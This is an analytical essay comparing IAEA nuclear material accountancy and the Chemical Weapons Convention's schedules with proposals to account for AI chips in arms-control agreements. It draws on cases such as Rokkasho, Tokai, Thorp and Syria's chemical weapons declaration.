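# Consumable materials and reusable equipment as the basis for arms-control accounting

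## What arms control counts, and how an AI chip differs from uranium

Arms-control agreements limit weapons or the means of making them, and most need a way for parties to check on each other. One common way is to keep an account of a material, part or machine needed to make the weapon. The state declares how much of this input it holds and where. Its factories and laboratories record what comes in and goes out, and inspectors compare the records with what they find on site. The best-known accounts of this kind are those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons do not use their uranium and plutonium in bombs. Researchers have since proposed agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) that would keep similar accounts of the specialised computer chips companies use to build and run AI systems. These chips differ from uranium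 in several ways, including that computing does not use them up as a reactor uses up uranium.

Accounting for an input is useful only if the input is hard to do without and can be tracked. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives both reasons for the IAEA's choice to account for uranium and plutonium. Getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, harder than designing or assembling one. Uranium and plutonium are also unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and emit radiation. If inspectors can locate all of a state's uranium and plutonium, they can conclude that none of it has gone into weapons. Declarations help even when a state lies in them, because a detailed lie is easier to catch. Syria, for example, said it had bought a large amount of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping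 documents listed its purpose as acid filtration.

The method has a large gap because the records cover only what somebody has entered. The older form of IAEA inspection concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb while under inspection. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest form.

### Operations, training and inference

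An AI accelerator, or chip for short, is a processor built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Nvidia's H100 is the usual example. Engineers measure the amount of work a chip does in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. They measure its speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), just as a car's speed is measured in kilometres per hour.

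To train a model, a developer runs a great deal of data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, until the network performs well. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. One training run takes far more computing than one answer, but models give a great many answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites older estimates from Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business that put inference at 80 to 90 percent of the AI workload. The same chips can do both, so counting them does not show how much training is going on.

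### Stocks and rates

A kilogram of plutonium is a stock. It limits how many bombs anybody can make from it, and the limit is the same next year as today. A machine holds no fixed quantity of product. It supplies a rate, and the product grows for as long as the machine runs:

output = number of machines × rate of each machine × time × share of the time used

Take 20,000 chips, the size of a cluster that Amazon's cloud business announced in 2023, and give each a rate of 10^15 FLOP/s, which is about right for an H100. Together they can do 2 × 10^19 operations a second. If they work 40 percent of the time, they finish 10^26 operations in about 145 days. Half as many chips would need 290 days and would end up with the same model. (In practice the last term of the formula has to cover slow hours as well as idle ones, since chips often run below their rated speed while they wait for data.)

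A US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 set reporting thresholds for both a total and a rate. Developers had to report any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train and any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

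A count of chips gives the maximum speed at which their owner can compute. To work out how much computing the owner has done, an inspector also needs to know how long the chips ran and how much of their capacity was used, and neither is visible on the chip. European regulators already accept this sort of calculation from developers. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a company may estimate the computing behind a model from how heavily it used its processors or from the model's design. But the company supplies these figures itself, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty technical mechanisms for monitoring and controlling chips, finds that none of the EU, the US and the UK has set up an independent technical way to check them.

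### Five differences that often run together

A reactor uses up part of its nuclear fuel by splitting some of the uranium and turning some into other elements. The IAEA removes material from its accounts once it has been consumed or diluted so that it can no longer be put to any nuclear use. A training run does not use up a chip, so chips would leave an account only through breakage, scrapping or sale, and someone would have to document each case. The count at the end of a year would also be the same whether the chips had done permitted or forbidden work.

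AI chips lose commercial value as they age. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, put rental prices in December 2025 at $2.10 an hour for the H100 and $1.35 for the older A100, barely above the cost of running them. It predicted that newer chips would make H100s uneconomic wherever electricity is short. But an uneconomic chip still works, and a government with a strong enough motive may not care about the electricity bill. An arms-control account would therefore have to keep tracking such chips long after they stopped being profitable to run.

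Uranium and chips also differ in form. Uranium is a powder, liquid or gas much of the time, so inspectors have to weigh and sample it. Every measurement carries some error, which the material balance, a comparison of the books with the measured stock, has to allow for, and a cheat can take a little from many containers. Chips are separate objects, so a cheat would more likely take a whole chip and leave a dummy in its place. Accounting would therefore rely on identifying each chip through serial numbers, seals, or what Ansari lists as physical unclonable functions, tiny manufacturing irregularities that could serve as a fingerprint. Nuclear accounting also covers some discrete items, and Baker notes that the IAEA tracks fuel assemblies by serial number. Because chip models differ in speed, adding them up requires a common unit such as the H100-equivalent, the number of H100s with the same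 performance.

AI chips also differ from uranium in their range of uses. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that uranium in quantity has two main uses, bombs and electricity. Electricity is general-purpose, but inspectors can control uranium without monitoring the people who use the electricity. Chips are general-purpose too, so control over how people use them applies to every user. The essay's author, who advised the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a technical way to identify dangerous uses while keeping the others private, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

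Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that nuclear inspectors can watch for bomb-grade enrichment and plutonium extraction because a power station needs neither, whereas no particular capability or mode separates a peaceful AI system from a harmful one. Their nuclear distinction is slightly too sharp, since Baker observes that the centrifuges that make reactor fuel can be rearranged to make weapon-usable uranium. Still, bomb-grade uranium is physically different from fuel, and inspectors can detect the difference in a sample, but a chip that has trained a forbidden model looks like any other chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes two main ways to limit AI through hardware, which are to ensure that nobody has the chips or that nobody uses them for the forbidden work.

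Scarcity can mean that few units exist or that few firms can make them. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls advanced data-centre chips rare, costly and hard to stockpile. They are costly, but factories mass-produce them as standard products, and an account would need an entry for each one, including those sold before the agreement began. The small number of firms could help, because inspectors at a few factories could record every new chip. Each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that coordinate their nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company. Ansari reports fewer than two dozen plants for chips in the advanced size classes as of 2023, and sketches scenarios in which this concentration lasts until roughly 2032 or 2036. Those dates are more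 illustrations than forecasts, but they suggest that the advantage is temporary.

Finally, radiation gives nuclear inspectors a check that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. Enrichment to weapons grade also scatters particles that inspectors can collect by wiping a surface with a cloth, and Baker sees no obvious counterpart for AI. A chip in a crate emits nothing, but a running cluster uses a lot of power. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. An owner might still hide such a site underground or inside another industrial plant, and Ansari notes that power draw alone does not distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Inspectors could therefore have a fair independent check on large running clusters, but hardly any on chips in storage or in transit. Chips do no computing while they are stored, though, whereas stored plutonium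 is already the material a bomb-maker needs.

### The chip as a centrifuge

Sastry and colleagues call the analogy between AI chips and uranium inexact, because the chip is where the processing happens and the material being processed is data. On this reading, a chip corresponds to a centrifuge, the spinning machine that separates lighter from heavier uranium, and a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant. Most comparisons instead put the chip in the place of the uranium. Sastry and colleagues also begin that way, comparing the fabrication and training that turn raw materials into chips and then into a model with the mining and enrichment that turn ore into reactor fuel or bomb material.

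The correction matters a good deal for accounting. At an enrichment plant, inspectors can count the machines and also track the uranium that passes through them. In a data centre, the material is data, which anyone can copy for almost nothing, and the product is a file of weights, which anyone with access can copy, so only the machines are left to count. The output relation holds for both kinds of machine, since engineers rate a centrifuge by its separative work per year much as they rate a chip in FLOP/s. But the centrifuge matches the chip on only some of the five differences.

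| | Uranium | Centrifuge | AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does use exhaust it? | Yes, in a reactor | No | No |
| Form | Often powder, liquid or gas | Separate machines | Separate chips |
| Main uses | Electricity and bombs | Enrichment, for either purpose | Many kinds of large computation |
| Supply | Relatively rare material | Specialised equipment | Mass production by very few firms |
| Outward signs | Radiation | Uranium particles | Heat and power draw, only when running |

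Ansari compares nuclear material accountancy to a registry that tracks each chip from factory to destruction. A register of centrifuges would be a closer parallel, because both would record where each device is but not what it has done. A counter built into each chip would record the operations the chip performs. Ansari considers the registry a near-term engineering task and says the counter still needs research.

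### Why hardware may still be governable

Sastry and colleagues nevertheless regard computing hardware as the most governable ingredient of AI. They compare it mainly with the other ingredients (data, algorithms and skilled people), and against those their case is strong. They cite four properties. Large clusters are detectable, and the supply chain is concentrated. Hardware is also quantifiable, because anyone can count chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth, whereas there is no good unit for talent. Finally, it is excludable. Two users cannot have the same computing power at the same moment, so whoever holds a chip can shut others out, if necessary by unplugging it. Algorithms are harder to restrict because any number of people can have the same one, as the US government found in the 1970s when it failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.

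AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) denies that AI has any excludable input comparable to plutonium or enriched uranium, and cites the smuggling of advanced Nvidia chips to China. Its disagreement with Sastry and colleagues is partly over what "excludable" means. Sastry and colleagues mean that the holder of a chip can exclude a user. The commentary is about whether a group of supplier states can exclude a rival state, which is much harder and depends on how long the rival takes to build its own industry. A treaty among states that all have chips would mostly need holders to be able to exclude users, along with a way to catch smuggling. Sastry and colleagues concede that as hardware and algorithms improve, a given capability will require less and cheaper computing, so a fixed limit on hardware weakens with time.

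According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the main part of the nuclear model that still applies to AI is the logic of controlling an input. Baker is hopeful about that logic because, with preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking chips would be no larger than those nuclear inspectors have managed before. The preparation includes developing methods for checking how people use hardware without exposing their secrets, which nuclear arms control never had to do.

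Ansari names four limits to the comparison. Chips are not radioactive, so diversion is harder to notice. The IAEA works by the consent of its member states and cannot enforce anything alone. The nuclear regime took decades to build and still has gaps, while AI moves faster. Model weights are digital files that people can copy. A new agency would face the problems of consent and slow institution-building whatever it counted. Ansari does not list durability, which affects the accounting more directly than either of those problems.

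Counting chips cannot solve the problem of copied weights. Sastry and colleagues point out that knowing how to design a bomb has seldom been enough to get one, because the material is still missing. By contrast, someone who obtains a trained model's weights can skip the training and run a copy on far less hardware. Every chip could be in its declared rack with its seal unbroken while a copy of the model they trained runs somewhere else.

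## How the account for plutonium in a processing plant balances

The IAEA's accounting method is easiest to follow in a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel from power reactors and extracts the plutonium that has formed in it. Anyone who steals the separated plutonium can make a bomb from it without enriching it first, and inside the plant it is mostly a liquid or a powder. Usually once a year, the operator cleans out the equipment, measures all the plutonium in a defined area and compares the total with the books. The IAEA (2022), in its glossary of safeguards terms, gives an equation that amounts to this:

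material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

Receipts here include every increase in the stock, and shipments every decrease, including waste and radioactive decay.

Two features of this account are worth looking for in anything else an agreement might count. The stock has to balance physically, so a secret removal leaves a shortage that someone can in principle measure. The account also has an end, because material used up in a reactor eventually leaves it.

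CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power, has published figures for one year at Rokkasho, Japan's large reprocessing plant. The figures cover the plant from the separation stage to storage.

| Entry for 2007 | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Stock on 1 January | 737 |
| Separated during the year | +1,880 |
| Shipped out | 0 |
| Moved to retained waste | −1.3 |
| Nuclear loss (mainly decay) | −2.7 |
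| Measured discards | −0.2 |
| Material unaccounted for | −1.3 |
| Stock on 31 December | 2,612 |

The books and the measurements differed by only 1.3 kg. That is reassuring, but an error can offset a loss by chance and leave only a small gap. Inspectors therefore need to know both the size of the gap and how large the errors could have been.

The check relies on conservation of mass. Plutonium can move, change its chemical form or stick to a pipe, but it disappears only through decay, which happens at a known rate. Once inspectors have measured the opening stock and the flows in and out, they can calculate how much should be left. If 20 kg has gone to a weapons laboratory, the closing stock will be 20 kg less than they calculated. They don't need to know what the plant was doing on a particular night or believe what the operator says about it.

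A cheat can still lie about quantities. The IAEA's glossary lists several methods, such as overstating shipments, understating receipts and borrowing plutonium from another plant while the inspectors are visiting. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the IAEA's standard text for agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons, therefore allows inspectors to make their own measurements, check the operator's instruments and obtain duplicate samples. A cheat can also take so little plutonium that the shortage looks like measurement error, which the glossary calls diversion into material unaccounted for. Independent measurements help less against this method, because the inspectors' instruments have errors too.

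An accident at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, shows that the balance can reveal a loss nobody at the plant knows about. According to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005), a broken feed pipe leaked 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. Several safety instruments were out of order. The accounting staff gave the first warning when they noticed that the plant was measuring less plutonium than the incoming fuel should have contained. But the leak had by then lasted eight months, and the plant took another month to confirm it. Euratom, the European inspectorate responsible for Thorp, aimed to detect a loss of 8 kg within one month.

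### Measurement error at a large plant

The 8 kg is one "significant quantity", the IAEA's term for the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a bomb. It allows for losses during manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass, the minimum that can sustain a chain reaction. For uranium, the figure is 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and 75 kg in low-enriched uranium, the kind whose stock the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited. An account of AI chips would need a similar threshold.

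Rokkasho is supposed to produce eight tonnes of plutonium a year at full capacity, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Japan could be building irresistible terrorist target, experts say* (2014). For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1 percent when the operator closes the balance:

8,000 kg × 1% = 80 kg = 10 significant quantities

Eight tonnes is a round upper figure. SRS Watch (2023), an American monitoring group, cites Japanese utilities' figure of 6.6 tonnes, which would make the uncertainty 66 kg, or about eight significant quantities. The calculation is also for the plant as designed, but Rokkasho is decades behind schedule, and JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry association, reports that Japan recovered no additional plutonium from reprocessing in 2025.

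The 80 kg is a standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical error, and reliable detection takes a much larger loss. If the errors follow a bell curve, inspectors who want no more than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm must set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or 132 kg. For a 95 percent chance of setting it off, the loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, for a total of 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) gives 246 kg for a plant of Rokkasho's size, evidently because it assumes a slightly lower plutonium output. A theft of 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if nothing were missing.

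Inspectors could lower the threshold and accept more false alarms. Lyman argued in 2005 that the extra false alarms were worth accepting, as they were at airports after the attacks of September 2001. He and his co-authors were more cautious in the 2014 paper, warning that frequent false alarms interrupt production and that operators who get used to them may ignore the alarm or switch it off.

Operators can also close the balance more often. In one week, a plant with an output of eight tonnes a year handles about 154 kg, and a 1 percent measurement error on that is only 1.5 kg. If the error on material already in the plant is ignored, inspectors could reliably detect a sudden loss of about 5 kg, which is less than a significant quantity. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that a full stock-taking at a large plant takes about a week. Near-real-time accountancy avoids this by using instruments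 to estimate how much plutonium is in the tanks and pipes while the plant runs, so its accuracy depends on those estimates. A thief could still take 150 grams a week and have about 8 kg after a year.

Inspectors also use seals and cameras, for example on tanks of dissolved plutonium, to detect removals too small to show up in the balance. The IAEA's model agreement treats seals and cameras as important complements to accounting. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that they can replace better accounting, because a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps to watch.

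All of this error comes from measuring bulk material. Where plutonium or uranium stays in intact items, such as fuel assemblies in storage, the IAEA expects the material unaccounted for to be exactly zero, and any other figure calls for an investigation. Likewise, an inspector who finds 19,999 chips where the books list 20,000 can tell without statistics that one is missing.

### Plutonium dust at Tokai

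In the late 1980s and early 1990s, a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan accumulated a gap of almost nine significant quantities between its recorded and measured plutonium, with no sign of theft. The plant, the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility, mixed plutonium oxide with uranium oxide to make reactor fuel. Workers handled the powder in glove boxes, which are sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls. Lyman reports that soon after the plant opened in 1988, the operator noticed an unusual amount of powder staying behind in the equipment. This residue, which engineers call hold-up, clings to surfaces and collects in corners and pores, so an ordinary stock-taking misses it even though the books still include it.

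The operator, the state-funded Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation, worked with the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States on a system for measuring the powder without opening the glove boxes. The results had an overall uncertainty of about 15 percent. By 1994 the material unaccounted for had reached about 69 kg, and 15 percent of that is just over 10 kg, which is more than one significant quantity. So even if all 69 kg was powder in the glove boxes, the measurements could not rule out, with 95 percent confidence, that enough for a bomb was missing. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the glove boxes, take out the powder and analyse it in a laboratory, but the operator refused.

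The dispute continued until May 1994, when the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the gap public. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* put the gap at 70 kg, enough for nine atomic bombs. WISE's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reports that Japanese officials confirmed the plutonium had gathered as dust in 17 glove boxes, and that a spokesman for the operator told reporters the company had never expected so much to stick.

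In The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan Seeks To Dispel Any Notion Of Plutonium Discrepancy*, a Dr. Takagi thought diversion unlikely but warned that other countries might suspect it if the IAEA could not say exactly where the plutonium was. North Korea, which was itself under suspicion at the time, soon used the issue against the agency. In a statement circulated by the IAEA (1994), a North Korean spokesman accused the agency of partiality and disputed its claim to have known about the hold-up all along.

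The operator then agreed to shut the plant, recover the powder and install equipment that would trap less of it. The work cost $100 million. In November 1996 the operator announced that it had reduced the gap to less than 10 kg, which might still have been more than one significant quantity. Lyman counts the case as a failure of accounting. The accounts plainly failed to provide timely warning, since the case took more than two years to resolve even after it became public. But they had correctly recorded a shortage, and because the plutonium was still in the plant, the operator could explain most of the shortage by taking the machines apart and cleaning them.

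Inspectors could not settle a dispute about how chips had been used by taking the machines apart, because chips hold no residue of past work. They would need a record made at the time, such as a log of the work or of the electricity the chips used, and would have to find out whether the owner had altered it.

### How material leaves the account

Paragraph 11 of the model agreement ends safeguards on material once the IAEA determines that it has been consumed or diluted, or that nobody can practicably recover it. An operator therefore can't clear a shortage just by declaring that the material is gone.

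Splitting atoms releases a known amount of heat, so accountants can use the operator's records of heat output, together with other operating data, to calculate how much uranium a reactor has used up. They enter that amount as nuclear loss. They use the same records to calculate how much plutonium has formed in the fuel, which they enter as nuclear production. The recorded amount of uranium falls while the recorded amount of plutonium rises, and the used fuel stays under safeguards because of the plutonium in it. Accounting for the material does eventually end, but for much of it this happens considerably later than the word "consumed" suggests.

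Other ways of removing material from the account have their own conditions. A state that wants to use nuclear material in alloys or ceramics can have safeguards lifted if the IAEA agrees that the material is practicably irrecoverable. Waste that the operator stores because recovery is impractical for the time being comes off the plant's inventory but stays under safeguards. A state can also ask for an exemption for up to one kilogram of plutonium in total, but the exemption ends if the state processes or stores that plutonium together with material under safeguards. Accounting continues after an export because responsibility for the material passes to the receiving state.

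A plant must measure the plutonium leaving by every route as carefully as the plutonium coming in, as a second case at Tokai shows. In January 2003 Japan admitted that the reprocessing plant there, which is separate from the fuel plant, had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than the incoming fuel should have contained. UN News (2003) reported that the operator had not adequately measured the material going into waste, and that the IAEA remained confident nobody had diverted any plutonium.

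Within a few months the government had revised the figures. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reports that 106 kg had gone into highly radioactive liquid waste, 29 kg had decayed in storage, and another 12 kg had probably stuck to discarded fuel tubes. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure. Even on the government's own figures, 59 kg was still missing, more than seven significant quantities.

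## Chemical precursors and chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Nuclear inspectors try to account for plutonium by the kilogram. They could not do the same for every ingredient of a chemical weapon, because many are ordinary industrial goods. Phosgene, which killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, is now a raw material for plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore uses lists, thresholds and annual declarations for chemicals. Separate rules cover the equipment that turns them into weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague collects declarations from the 193 member states and sends inspectors.

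### The three schedules

The treaty sorts the chemicals it monitors into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 has nerve agents such as sarin, blister agents such as mustard gas, and a few chemicals one step away from them. These have very few peaceful uses, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. A state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 consists mostly of precursors (chemicals used to make weapon agents) that have some commercial use. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry often makes in bulk, including phosgene.

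A plant that handles less than a certain amount in a year doesn't have to declare anything. OPCW inspectors may visit plants above a second, higher threshold. India's national authority for the treaty, NACWC, publishes the inspection thresholds and notes that they are generally ten times the declaration thresholds, although for Schedule 3 the factor is less than seven.

| Chemicals | Plant declares above (per year) | Inspectors may visit above (per year) |
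|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A: BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A: the others | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B: mostly precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

For Schedule 2, a plant reaches the threshold by producing, processing or consuming the chemical. For Schedule 3, only production counts.

States also report national totals. Under the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (the Verification Annex), each state declares how much of every Schedule 2 chemical it produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported in the previous calendar year, and breaks down the trade by country. For Schedule 3 chemicals, which are the scheduled chemicals industry uses most, it declares production, imports and exports, but not consumption.

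In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) lists 229 Schedule 2 sites and 374 Schedule 3 sites open to inspection. Inspectors visited 42 Schedule 2 sites and 10 Schedule 3 sites that year. At that rate, a Schedule 2 site would be inspected about every five or six years and a Schedule 3 site about every 37 years. Of the 102 states that filed declarations on the previous year's activities, 76 met the deadline.

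### One precursor from the port to the product

Thiodiglycol, listed in part B of Schedule 2, is a precursor of mustard gas. It is also a solvent for inks and textile dyes, and chemical companies use it to make polymers. Suppose a company imports 15 tonnes in a year. It converts 11 tonnes into a polymer, blends 3 tonnes into 30 tonnes of ink and keeps the last tonne in a tank.

The exporting state should declare 15 tonnes sent, and the importing state 15 tonnes received. The company must also declare its own figures, and inspectors may visit because it consumes more than 10 tonnes.

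Under the treaty, the company has "consumed" the 11 tonnes, meaning that a reaction has converted them into another chemical. The resulting polymer is on no schedule, and the accounting ends there. Blending ink counts as "processing", a physical step that leaves the thiodiglycol chemically unchanged. But the member states have agreed that mixtures containing 30 percent or less of a part B chemical need no declaration, and this ink contains 10 percent. The 3 tonnes in the ink are therefore no longer accounted for either, much as the IAEA stops accounting for diluted uranium.

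A Schedule 2 plant declares how much of a chemical it made, used and traded during the year, but not how much it had in stock at the beginning and end. (Schedule 1 facilities, of which there are only 28, do report their stocks.) The equation for material unaccounted for needs both stock figures, so it can't be completed from the declarations alone. If a plant's declarations account for 14 of 15 tonnes, they don't show whether the missing tonne is in the plant's tank or in a weapons laboratory.

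Only a visit can settle the matter. Inspectors at a Schedule 2 site check that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals there, that the quantities match the declaration and that nothing has gone to a prohibited use. They mostly inspect the plant and its records. The OPCW took samples for analysis in only 6 of its 200 industrial inspections in 2024. None of the 200 ended with a recorded "uncertainty", the OPCW's term for a question of compliance that inspectors could not resolve. In 108 cases, however, inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration.

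### Why the exporter's and importer's figures differ

The trade declarations should provide an independent check because two governments report the same shipment, but the two reports usually disagree. For 2023, states declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals between members, and 807 of these were above the declaration threshold. The OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of the 807, or 70 percent, involving 89 states.

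Mismatches between the exporter's and importer's figures may have innocent explanations. If the 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol leave port on 28 December and arrive on 9 January, the exporter may enter them under one year and the importer under the next. The figures would then disagree for both years even though nothing is missing. One side may report the weight of a solution while the other reports only the chemical dissolved in it. If a cargo passes through a third country, one side may record it under the wrong trading partner.

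The 70 percent figure is a poor result after sixteen years of effort. States had no common definitions of "import" and "export" until 2008, when, according to the WTO, they adopted definitions based on physical movement and valid only for these declarations. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2013) then added an annex on resolving discrepancies, and governments were still comparing methods at a workshop in Madrid in October 2024 (OPCW 2025).

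Senders' and receivers' figures for Schedule 1 chemicals nearly always match. States declared 29 transfers for 2023, and both sides had notified and declared 28 of them. Both must notify the OPCW of each transfer at least 30 days ahead, so states reconcile individual shipments instead of annual totals. The small number of transfers must also help.

Seven in ten large transfers produce a mismatch, so a mismatch is weak evidence of diversion. By comparison, the alarm in the plutonium example had a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The quantities are also much larger. Members traded about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals in 2023, and a 1 percent error in that figure would be nearly 5,700 tonnes, more than four times Syria's entire declared stock of agents and precursors. This comparison is a bit unfair, because the trade figure covers 124 countries and inspectors would look at one country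 at a time, but it shows why the treaty's drafters didn't attempt a nuclear-style balance for bulk chemicals.

### Machines that must be destroyed

The rules for equipment apply to plants that have made chemical weapons or were built to make them. Article II of the Convention defines such a plant by its "final technological stage". The definition covers equipment designed, built or used since 1946 for a stage in which the material flowing through would contain a Schedule 1 chemical, or another potential weapon chemical for which the state has no permitted use above one tonne a year. According to the treaty text published by NACWC, a plant is exempt if the chemical is an unavoidable by-product and makes up no more than 3 percent of the output, though the plant must still be open to inspection.

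Within a weapons plant, the Verification Annex distinguishes specialised from standard equipment. Specialised equipment includes:

- the main production line, with its reactors and its separation and purification units, and anything else that has touched the agent or would touch it in operation
- machines that fill munitions
- items built or installed especially for weapons production, such as corrosion-resistant vessels, air filters and containment enclosures beyond what a commercial plant would have

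Standard equipment is anything the chemical industry generally uses that isn't classed as specialised equipment, including fire extinguishers. The OPCW's text of the annex requires the owner to declare a site diagram, a process flow diagram and an inventory of buildings, specialised equipment and its spare parts. This is item accounting for items that are meant to be destroyed.

By default, a state must destroy all of a chemical weapons plant's equipment, both specialised and standard, and its buildings. The treaty allows a state to convert a plant to peaceful work only on request and in exceptional cases. The state must then destroy the specialised equipment and remove the special features of the buildings, but it may keep the standard equipment. The converted plant must be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any other civilian factory. It may not handle Schedule 1 or Schedule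 2 chemicals, and inspectors keep a right of access for ten years. By the end of 2023, the OPCW had certified all 97 declared weapons plants, in 14 states, as either destroyed (74) or converted (23).

The treaty has no inventory of ordinary multipurpose reactors outside these plants. Such a reactor is basically a heated vessel with a stirrer, in which a company might make a painkiller one month and a pesticide the next. The owner of a vessel from a sarin production line has to list and destroy it, but an identical vessel in a drug factory may have no entry of its own. Inspectors would learn little about what either had made by counting both, and they would have to track equipment across the whole chemical industry. The same problem arose with the fermenters in Iraq's biological programme.

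Members of the Australia Group, an informal association of supplier states, require export licences for certain corrosion-resistant reactors. But a licence covers only the sale and doesn't provide a continuing record of where the reactor is or what is in it.

### A ban that depends on purpose

Under the general purpose criterion, every toxic chemical and every precursor is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. The ban covers far more than the chemicals listed in the treaty's schedules, which mainly determine what states must report, so a government cannot escape it by inventing an unlisted agent.

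Chlorine, for example, is on none of the three schedules, and waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water, but a cylinder of chlorine meant to be dropped on a town is a chemical weapon. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council asked Syria to declare all its chemical weapons, including any chlorine it held for purposes the treaty prohibits. That request could not have been based on a list of substances, because Syria was entitled to own chlorine for other purposes.

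National laws can look odd as a result. Read literally, Pakistan's law for carrying out the treaty, reproduced by Derechos, bans most chemistry and then permits nearly all of it. It forbids people to make, use or possess any discrete organic chemical, a category that includes alcohol and aspirin, "except for permitted purposes".

Inspectors can compare the quantity of a chemical a company holds with its stated purpose, even though they can't measure the company's intentions. An ink maker whose orders call for 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol but whose warehouse holds 500 tonnes would have to explain the excess. This comparison works because civilian demand for most weapon precursors is limited. It would work less well for AI chips, because a company can give a lawful reason for owning almost any number of them.

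### Syria's declaration and what it left out

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and precursors, mostly precursors that its forces had not yet turned into agent. For comparison, the eight states that have declared chemical weapons stockpiles reported about 72,300 tonnes in total.

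Syria destroyed equipment first. In October 2013, Syrian workers under international supervision used cutting torches and angle grinders to destroy bomb casings, warheads and the machines for mixing agents and filling munitions. By the end of the month, the OPCW announced that Syria had made the critical equipment at all its declared production, mixing and filling plants unusable. Inspectors had visited 21 of the 23 declared sites. The other two were too dangerous to reach, but Syria said it had moved their equipment to sites the inspectors did visit.

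Removing the declared chemicals from Syria took until mid-2014, and other states then destroyed them. Disabling the machines quickly made the remaining precursors less dangerous, because the army would have had trouble turning its stock into usable weapons without those machines. By the declared figures, the operation was a complete success. The OPCW's monthly report for May, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), confirms that all 27 declared production facilities and all the chemicals removed in 2014 have been destroyed.

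Syria's initial declaration of its chemical weapons programme was incomplete. Syria amended it 20 times, adding a production facility, four research and development facilities, activities involving six more chemical warfare agents and a substantial amount of munitions. From 2014 onwards, OPCW staff raised 26 issues about gaps and contradictions in the declaration, and they had settled only 7 when the government fell in December 2024. The other 19 concerned potentially large quantities of agents and munitions.

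Chemical traces raised some of these questions. In November 2018, inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at the Barzah site of Syria's main military research centre. Six years later, the matter was still open because the inspectors were waiting for Syria to explain why the chemical had been there.

Seals did not always help either. Inspectors had put cylinders linked to a 2018 attack on Douma into sealed containers and told the Syrians not to move them without written consent. Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) recounts that Syria later said an air strike had destroyed the cylinders, at a site 60 km from where they were supposed to be. Item accounting also requires inspectors to return often enough to notice that an object has gone, which is harder than identifying and sealing it.

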